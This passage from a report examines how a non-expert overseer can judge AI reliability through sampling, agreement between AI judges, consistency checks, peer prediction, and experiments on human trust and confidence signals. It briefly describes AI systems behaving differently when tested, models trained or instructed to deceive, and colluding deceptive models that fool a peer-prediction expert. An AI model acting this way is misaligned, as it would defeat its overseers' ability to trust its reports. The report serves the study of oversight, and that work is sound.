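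### Which reports a clean record covers

The 3/*n* rule assumes that every report had the same chance of being in the sample. If the vendor picks the 60 reports, a clean result may show only that the vendor can find 60 true ones.

Even a random sample can provide very little information about a small but dangerous group of reports. In a month with 900 reports on screen text and 100 on the payment code, a sample of 60 will contain about six payment reports. If all 60 are true, the upper bound on the share of false reports is 5% overall but about 39% for payment reports. The manager would do better to have the specialist check 60 of the 100 payment reports. If all 60 were true, she could conclude with 95% confidence that at most three of the other 40 were false. This conclusion is so strong because he would have checked most of the group, but it applies only to that month's reports. For the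 system's future reports on payment code, the bound would still be about 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use. The same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and they knew of no way to use a record from one setting to predict reliability in another. A clean record on invoicing software therefore gives no bound on reliability for a new task such as managing passwords. The record also does not carry over to a new version, since a bad repair could make a program worse by any amount.

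The inference also fails if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. A laboratory might measure 98% reliability on cases that the system can recognise as a test, while its reports in ordinary use are less reliable. The manager has an advantage over the laboratory because she can draw her sample at random from reports that the system has already delivered. The system cannot have treated those reports differently unless it could predict her choice. But she could still miss behaviour that depends on a rare condition. For example, a system that gave false reports only about code from one supplier would pass every check in a month when that supplier sent nothing.

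### Agreement between two systems

A second AI system costs less than a specialist, so the manager might have systems A and B each judge whether the same 1,000 changes are safe, and rely on the answers they agree on. How much this helps depends on how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

| Of 1,000 changes | Both 90% accurate, independent errors | Both 90% accurate, B repeats 60% of A's errors | Both 10% accurate, independent errors |
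|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 | 810 |
| A and B disagree | 180 | 80 | 180 |
| Share on which they agree | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Share right when they agree | 98.8% | 93.5% | 1.2% |

If systems A and B each judge 90% of changes correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of changes and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82%, and 81/82 of those shared answers (about 99%) are right. Now suppose that, over 1,000 changes, B repeats 60 of A's 100 errors and makes 40 of its own. Both are then right on 860 changes and wrong on 60, so they agree on 920, and 860/920 of the shared answers (about 93%) are right. The systems agree more often than before, which might reassure a manager, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

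More generally, if the accuracies are *a* and *b* and the errors are independent, the systems agree with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) starts from this formula to measure how far two models agree beyond chance. Replacing *a* with 1 − *a* and *b* with 1 − *b* doesn't change the result, so two systems that are each 10% accurate also agree 82% of the time. A system that is good overall could be that inaccurate on changes that an attacker has disguised to look safe, though 10% accuracy may sound absurd because anyone could reverse the answers and be right 90% of the time.

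Adding a third system helps only under strong assumptions. If all three pairs agree 82% of the time and all errors are independent, the formula implies that the systems are either all 90% accurate or all 10% accurate. The manager can rule out 10% if she can assume the systems are better than chance. But if each pair shares errors as in the middle column and agrees 92% of the time, the same calculation puts their accuracy at about 96%, when it is really 90%.

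Disagreements are useful in a simpler way, because one of the two answers must be wrong. If the errors are independent and the specialist settles all 180 disagreements, he will find 90 of A's 100 errors. If B repeats 60% of A's errors, he will have 80 disagreements to settle and will find only 40 of A's errors.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable,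 in a comparison of 130 models.

When one model grades another's work, mistakes they share can distort the grades. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Systems A and B in the middle column of the table also have an error correlation of 0.56, so that example is realistic for current models.

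Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation *ρ* into an effective number of independent judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of independent judges is about 1.4 for these three models. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by prompting five smaller models in two ways each. The average correlation between these judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The effective number measures how much shared errors reduce the statistical evidence, but it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. When they combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the effective number was 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

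Two systems can make the same mistakes even if neither has influenced the other, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. Suppose A and B are always right on 800 easy changes and independently right half the time on 200 hard ones. Each is 90% accurate overall, but both will be wrong on about 50 changes, instead of the 10 expected if their errors were independent across all 1,000. Difficulty may not fully explain the errors that leading models share, because Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for it, as measured by weaker models, barely changed the correlation on the main set of cases. Models can also make the same mistake because they use the same method. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which generally favours consensus between models, describes a physics problem about a particle accelerator that four models set up in the same way. All four answered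 2,500 revolutions, but the correct answer was 3,536.

Majority voting can still be worthwhile when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The new study used AI coding agents instead, with different models and programming languages, and 48 of their versions passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, each of these versions failed 387 times on average. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority output of three versions reduced the average to 131 failures, and about two-thirds of the three-version combinations had none.

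*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a less favourable result. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two results are compatible, because a vote can beat the average member and still lose to the best one. An overseer without ground truth doesn't know which model is best, so a vote may be reasonable, as long as she doesn't treat a large majority as near-certainty.

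The overseer can't easily verify that two systems fail independently, either. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the failure rate of a three-program voting system at 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

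A low measured correlation between judges' votes does not show that their majority is reliable. When Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key to simulate errors concentrated among judges with a shared weakness, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. The manager could have the specialist check a random sample of the changes that both systems call safe. If sixty checks found no errors, that would put an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate among such changes, however strongly the systems' errors are correlated.

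### Consistency checks

If the manager has only one system, she can ask it the same question twice in different words. If both wordings ask the same thing, at least one answer is wrong whenever the two contradict each other. If the system contradicts itself on 60 of 1,000 changes, at least 60 of its 2,000 answers are wrong, so its error rate on them is at least 3%. Consistency checks give a lower bound on the error rate, whereas checking a sample and finding no errors gives an upper bound.

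*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's consistency across repeated answers predicts its accuracy. Participants asked models each question 50 times. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and those answers were wrong 48% of the time. A smaller version of the model was slightly more accurate overall but less consistent. Greater consistency went with greater accuracy for every model and test, but the link was weak, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 is an old model, though Ding found similar overconfidence in an exploratory check of newer Claude models.

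Introducing new information before asking again may help expose wrong answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight sampled answers all agreed. On three sets of questions, 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on the hardest set 79% were. Asking again with evidence against the answer changed 14–27% of the wrong answers on the first three sets, but only 3–6% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested.

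Suppose an overseer runs such a check on 1,000 unanimous answers, 150 of which are wrong, and the counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. The check would flag 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones, so nearly half the flagged answers would be wrong. But 120 of the 936 unflagged answers would also be wrong. The overseer could use the check to decide which answers a specialist should review first, but the error rate among the unflagged answers would be about 13%, only slightly below the original 15%.

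### Peer prediction

Peer prediction goes further than counting agreements by scoring a report on how much it helps to predict somebody else's report. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that such scores can make honesty stable even if nobody ever learns the truth, meaning that each participant does best by being honest if everyone else is honest and all share the same prior beliefs. The method requires each participant's information to be related to the others'. A known weakness of Miller's version is that uninformative reporting can also be stable and may score as well.

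Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a later version for language models. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely B's answer is before and after seeing A's. A's score is

ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

Suppose A and B each call 10% of changes unsafe, and both call the same 4% of changes unsafe. Before seeing A's answer, the expert gives a 10% chance that B will call a change unsafe. If A calls it unsafe, the chance rises to 40%. A then scores ln(0.40/0.10) = 1.39 if B also calls it unsafe, and ln(0.60/0.90) = −0.41 if B calls it safe. If A reports honestly, it averages about 0.037 per change. If A called every change safe while the expert still assumed its answers were honest, it would average about −0.008.

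Qiu and colleagues prove that, when all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is stable and no other stable arrangement scores higher. When prior beliefs differ, they prove an approximate version for a sufficiently large and varied pool of models. But another arrangement can score equally well. If every model swapped "safe" and "unsafe", and the expert expected this, their answers would predict one another just as well. Honest reports can also be wrong. If A and B both overlook a security hole and call the change safe, A still gets a small positive score.

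Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and this restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A model that directly judged the answers of deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size did worse than guessing, but peer prediction still worked with size differences of more than 100 times.

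The scores were much less informative about single answers. Their correlation with whether an answer was correct was at most 0.19, and it was negative when the largest expert was used. Averaged over whole subjects, the scores correlated fairly well with accuracy in science and mathematics (0.66) and less well elsewhere (0.33), but in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56). The theorems also don't cover collusion. In one test with four participants, the expert rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive, though a smaller expert did better.

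The manager could use peer prediction to compare two vendors' systems, but the scores are relative, so she could not learn from them whether 98% or 60% of a system's reports are true. She would also have to choose an expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers, and she would need the specialist again to do that.

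## Experiments on whether people's reliance follows an AI's accuracy

Evidence that a system is unreliable helps an overseer only if she then relies on the system less. If the manager's specialist finds eight false reports in a sample of 60, the manager should accept fewer reports or have more of them checked. Experiments suggest that people often don't make this adjustment, even when they have seen the errors themselves.

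Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a well-known experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a mock fire. The researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter. All of them followed it, however badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

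The researchers suggest that the volunteers, under time pressure, saw the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Some volunteers may also have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment. The manager has more time to think than the volunteers did, but she rarely sees the system make a mistake.

### Four experiments with a language model

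Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied a situation closer to hers. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). Each question had two possible answers, and participants got about half right, which is no better than guessing.

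Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text conversations. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many participants adopted its answer. In some versions, participants received feedback in the form of the correct answer after each conversation.

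| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: AI, participant mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
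| 4: Human, participant mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The 123 students in Experiment 1 received feedback and relied less on the assistant that had always been wrong than on the one that had always been right. Reliance on the assistant that had been right half the time was in between, but its differences from the other two were not statistically significant on this measure.

An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants on the fifth question, but participants felt very unsure about that question, with an average confidence of 21%. Jones and colleagues estimate that someone with confidence *c* would switch answers by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which averaged about 40% here. In the first four conversations, which were about questions on which participants felt sure, the assistant's success at persuading them fell from 56% to 35% as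 the feedback accumulated.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students and no feedback. The assistant's record then made no difference, even between the group whose assistant had been right every time and the group whose assistant had been wrong every time. Nearly everyone gave in, which left little room for a difference to show, but participants' confidence also moved towards the assistant's answer by almost the same amount in each group (46, 43 and 45 points out of 100).

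Experiment 3 made persuasion harder. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. For the last question, they chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk people out of a right answer they were, on average, 95% sure of. With feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded 67% of participants, compared with 21% for the never-right one. Without feedback, the never-right assistant persuaded more people than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

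Feedback did not protect everyone in this experiment. Of the participants who had learned that the assistant was right four times out of four, 67% gave up a correct answer for its false fifth answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant but no feedback. Feedback brought the first group's trust closer to the assistant's past accuracy, and it was reasonable for them to trust an adviser with a perfect record. But they could not tell from that record that the fifth answer was false.

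About half the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming an answer. With feedback, these messages persuaded 25% of people when earlier messages had been right and 6% when they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People therefore seem to learn an AI's record much as they learn whether any other clue is reliable. Conversation mainly made the advice more persuasive, with 42% of people accepting the answer after a conversation and 17% after a bare message. Across the experiments, the assistant also succeeded more often when it began by flattering the participant, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

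In Experiment 4, adults recruited online took advice either from a newer model, GPT-5, or from another participant. Everyone received feedback, and no adviser was always wrong. The AI brought people to its answer in 83% of all conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. The AI was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the human advisers' records made little difference. The human advisers were not experts, and the researchers told them which answer to defend. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the manager would respond to a qualified engineer.

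Before the AI in Experiment 4 had any track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. An exploratory comparison that better accounted for whether the AI was arguing for a true answer did find a rise, from 74% to 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems mostly starts high and falls when feedback reveals errors. If so, an overseer who gets no feedback may keep her initial trust.

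### Noticing errors without relying less

After the last conversation, participants rated their adviser on scales from 1 to 7. In Experiment 2, those with the always-right assistant rated how often it said incorrect things at 3.0 on average, and those with the never-right assistant at 4.0, so they noticed some difference even without feedback. The gap was small given how much the assistants differed in accuracy, and participants' behaviour showed no difference. In Experiment 3, participants without feedback did not rate the never-right assistant worse for errors, but they did find it more deceptive and less persuasive.

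The gap between ratings and behaviour also appeared when participants had feedback. In Experiment 1, they rated the assistant that was never right only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still adopted its final answer.

People also resisted particular false claims without becoming warier of the assistant. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among participants without feedback who disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded 81% when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for the false one. Yet those who had heard only false arguments were just as easy to persuade in the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The manager might likewise reject a report because invoices no longer print, then accept the next report about security as readily as before.

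This resistance depended on how sure people were of their own answers. Pooling the experiments, the researchers estimated that among people who were 90% sure, the AI succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when arguing for the truth than when arguing for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% sure, the advantage was only about one point. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. An overseer who lacks expertise will probably have few firm, correct beliefs to check a system's reports against.

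Some participants may have had some sense that the assistant was unreliable but not acted on it, like Carter's Sherlock, who judged a risk soundly but let a coin decide. This comparison is uncertain because participants gave their ratings after the final conversation, and some may have formed a judgement only when surveyed. Their earlier decisions to accept or reject the advice may also have influenced their ratings. Collecting the ratings before the last conversation would test the comparison better.

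Participants were also poor at working out why an assistant was wrong. In Experiment 1, they thought the assistant that was never right was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to mislead them (5.9). An overseer who suspects an honest mistake might ask the system to check its work, but this would help little if the system had been instructed to defend the wrong answer.

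### Why people adjusted to human advisers without feedback

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Jones and colleagues describe one task in which people guessed the dates of historical events and could adjust to the quality of the advice without learning the correct dates.

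The advisers in that task gave a year and a range, which offered several clues to how much they knew. An adviser who dates the signing of the US Constitution to between 1100 and 2020 clearly doesn't know. A guess of 1450 is obviously wrong, while 1778 is close enough to fit what a participant half remembers. A choice between two answers provides fewer such clues, and a fluent language model may be able to make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

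In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) used a simpler task, also with two possible answers. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box held more. They then heard recorded advice from one of four virtual advisers, who were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and could revise their answer. Half the participants never learned whether a particular answer was correct, but the more accurate advisers still influenced them more. These participants also rated the more accurate advisers as more trustworthy, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This is roughly the reverse of what Jones and colleagues found in Experiment 2, where participants' ratings showed some sensitivity to accuracy but their behaviour showed none.

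A person can learn about an adviser without feedback by noticing how often the two of them agree. The formula for agreement between two AI systems with independent errors, *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), also applies here, with *a* as the person's accuracy and *b* as the adviser's. Pescetelli and Yeung adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. By this formula, a participant would agree with the better advisers on about 62% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. Each participant heard from each adviser about 100 times, and so had some chance to notice the difference.

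People can judge an adviser's accuracy better by taking their own confidence into account. If someone is 80% sure of her answer, and her confidence is well calibrated, an adviser who disagrees has a 20% chance of being right. If she is only 55% sure, the adviser has a 45% chance, so the disagreement is much weaker evidence against him. She can even learn that an adviser is more accurate than she is, because a good adviser will tend to agree when she is sure and disagree when she is guessing. She can't learn this by just counting agreements, because that treats every disagreement as the adviser's mistake.

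The experiments by Jones and colleagues left no room for either method. The first four questions always included two that the participant had got right and two that they had got wrong, so *a* was ½, and the formula becomes

½*b* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½,

whatever the adviser's accuracy. The always-right assistant agreed with the participant's two right answers and disagreed with the two wrong ones. The never-right assistant did the opposite. Both agreed twice and disagreed twice, and confidence was little help because participants felt sure of all four answers. The researchers arranged this deliberately, and it means that Experiments 2 and 3 do not show that people can never adjust without feedback.

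They do, however, resemble the manager's situation when she judges whether a change contains a security hole. If she can only guess, she will agree with any system about half the time. She can expect to learn more from disagreements about whether invoices print, because her own judgement on that is much better than chance.

Learning from agreement also misleads people when the adviser shares their mistakes. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that a password stored in the program's code is safe there, and the system makes the same mistake. Every report that repeats the mistake will agree with her and may increase her trust. In further experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advisers' judgements correlate with the participants' own, and trust without feedback differed from trust with feedback in the ways they had predicted.

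The experiments on AI advice have other limits. The only two without feedback used students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right. Each student had five short conversations in a single session, whereas an overseer may work with a system for years. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and few systems in ordinary use have instructions to defend false answers. Accidental errors may be easier to spot than deliberate deception, or harder, because a model that wasn't trying to mislead would give fewer signs of deception. Feedback in the experiments was either immediate and certain or absent, while the manager's is usually late and partial. The results are good evidence that people who lack both feedback and relevant knowledge don't learn how accurate an AI is from a few conversations, but much weaker evidence about what people might learn over months.

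### Explanations and richer displays

If the reports alone don't reveal a system's accuracy, its designers could show the overseer more of how it reached its conclusions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tried this with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. Half the participants saw only the overall verdict. The others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

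The richer display made people accept more advice, whether or not it was right. They accepted 74.7% of correct verdicts, up from 69.8%, but rejected only 35.8% of wrong ones, down from 41.9%. Over 1,000 cars, they would accept about 37 more correct verdicts and reject about 15 fewer wrong ones. The net gain of about 22 correct decisions was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

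If the display changed people's behaviour in the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, it would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI was right more than about 55% of the time. With an AI that was right 40% of the time, people would make about 17 fewer correct decisions per 1,000. An overseer who doesn't know a system's reliability therefore can't tell whether a display like this is helping her.

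The change came almost entirely from cases in which the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict. In those cases, the display raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes. When the verdicts conflicted, the display had almost no effect. In a system where conflict predicted errors, people might learn to use it, but this experiment gave them no feedback to learn from.

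Some participants also read a written explanation of the AI's advice. Explanations raised acceptance of correct verdicts by about five percentage points and had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong ones. Participants who saw both the richer display and the explanations did best, with 66.9% of decisions correct, compared with 61.8% for those who saw neither. They would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar finding from an analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

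Explanations may be more useful when readers can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. Those who also read the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, better than the AI. They accepted more of its correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of its errors, though still under half (47.5% against 27.5%).

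The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. In one study, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8% but made them more confident. In a second puzzle study, people who read written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. However, each group had 20 people, and the differences between the kinds of support were not significant.

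The contrast may arise because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question's text, sentence by sentence, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. For the manager, an explanation of why some code is secure is probably more like the description of a visual pattern, because she can't compare it with the code.

Many current systems also display what looks like their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such displays encourage people to see the system as a thinker worth deferring to, even though the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment, but it fits the finding that explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

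### Sources, warnings and prompts to think first

Measures to help people rely on AI appropriately have had mixed results. They improved appropriate reliance in seven of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviewed a partly different set of studies, distinguishes between noticing that an answer might be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. This may explain the mixed results, because a measure can affect one step without affecting the next. Most studies recorded only the last step, so it is often unclear where a measure failed.

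Citing sources was among the more dependable ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when the AI visibly contradicted itself, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may just make it feel complete. But sources help only if people open them, and Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them. Even if the manager opened a linked security bulletin, she might not be able to tell whether it applied to her software.

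General warnings seem to do little. In one study in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another measure made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less likely to believe particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. With a notice that the system often misses holes in payment code, the manager would know which reports to send to the specialist. But somebody with access to the ground truth would first have to discover that pattern.

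Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, such as by asking for their own answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such prompts in 2021 with decisions about nutrition. According to Mishra and colleagues, the prompts reduced overreliance but demanded more effort. They may be less effective against a persuasive system. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also committed to an answer before the conversation, yet most of those who received no feedback in Experiment 2 gave it up.

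How much people think may matter more than when they think. In the first three of those experiments, people who said they tend to think hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade, while people who claimed expertise in the subject were not. This result may not apply to the manager, because the participants could at least reason about canoes and probabilities, whereas she has no answer of her own about a security hole. A prompt would probably help her more if it asked whether anyone had tested the system on this kind of change.

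## Experiments on confidence signals and people's awareness of their own judgement

When the manager has no view of her own on whether a change is secure, the system's stated confidence may be all that distinguishes its report from the others. That confidence can replace her own checking only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong and she responds appropriately to the difference.

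### Metacognitive sensitivity

Two calibrated systems can differ greatly in metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose system A gives 80% confidence to each of 100 reports, and 80 of them are true. An engineer who has time to check only 50 must pick them at random, and will find about 10 of the 20 false ones. System B is also calibrated and right 80 times in 100, but it gives 96% confidence to 50 reports, of which 48 are true, and 64% to the other 50, of which 32 are true. An engineer who checks the 50 less confident reports will find 18 of the 20 false ones.

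A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a system gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for system A, 0.75 for system B and 1 for a system whose confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. A vendor with test results can often fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, such as by printing "70%" wherever the system used to print "90%". Relabelling can't fix poor sensitivity, because it doesn't change how the reports rank.

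A system that performs well on a task will usually have a higher AUC than one that performs poorly, even if both are equally good at judging their own answers. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone can tell safe changes from unsafe ones. If we picture the evidence for the two kinds of change as two overlapping bell curves, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge, who used all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the confidence ratings we observe. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. If a system's d′ is 2 and its meta-d′ is 1.5, its M-ratio is 0.75, which means its confidence ratings did not reflect all the information it had about its own mistakes.

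The manager mostly needs the AUC, because the time the engineer saves depends on how well confidence separates correct reports from incorrect ones. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer, who wants to know whether a low AUC comes from poor self-assessment or a hard task.

### How well AI systems judge their own answers

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested GPT-5 and two other language models on three simple tasks, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence helped distinguish their correct answers from their mistakes, but less well than it could have. In most cases the models also became more reluctant to give an answer when the prompt described that answer as risky. The manager could therefore try telling her system that a false report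 of safety is very harmful, which would probably lead to fewer such reports but more false alarms.

Stated percentages can also mislead because models reuse a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct. Asking for a number between 0 and 20 instead raised every model's M-ratio a little, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. These ratios are hard to compare with Servajean and Servajean's, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings as well.

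Developers have since released stronger models, but these don't necessarily give better warnings. In their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate. One study they cover found that long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing their own answers.

### Learning what a system's confidence means

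People might learn from experience to correct for a system that is too confident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the answer was correct. They were told immediately whether their judgement was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants couldn't check the AI by looking and could do well only by learning what its confidence meant.

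The researchers made the AI right half the time and assigned each participant to one of four patterns of confidence.

| Pattern of confidence | Best rule for accepting | Right judgements, rounds 1–10 | Right judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

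People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. The reversed pattern was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants never learned it, meaning they were right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed under the other patterns.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person turns the stated confidence *c* into her own estimate *v* of the chance that the AI is right:

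log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the estimate at every level of confidence, and *w* is sensitivity to confidence, or how much the estimate changes with the stated confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. According to the model, participants began on average with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. They would have expected an AI that stated 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and one that stated 90% to be right about 89% of the time.

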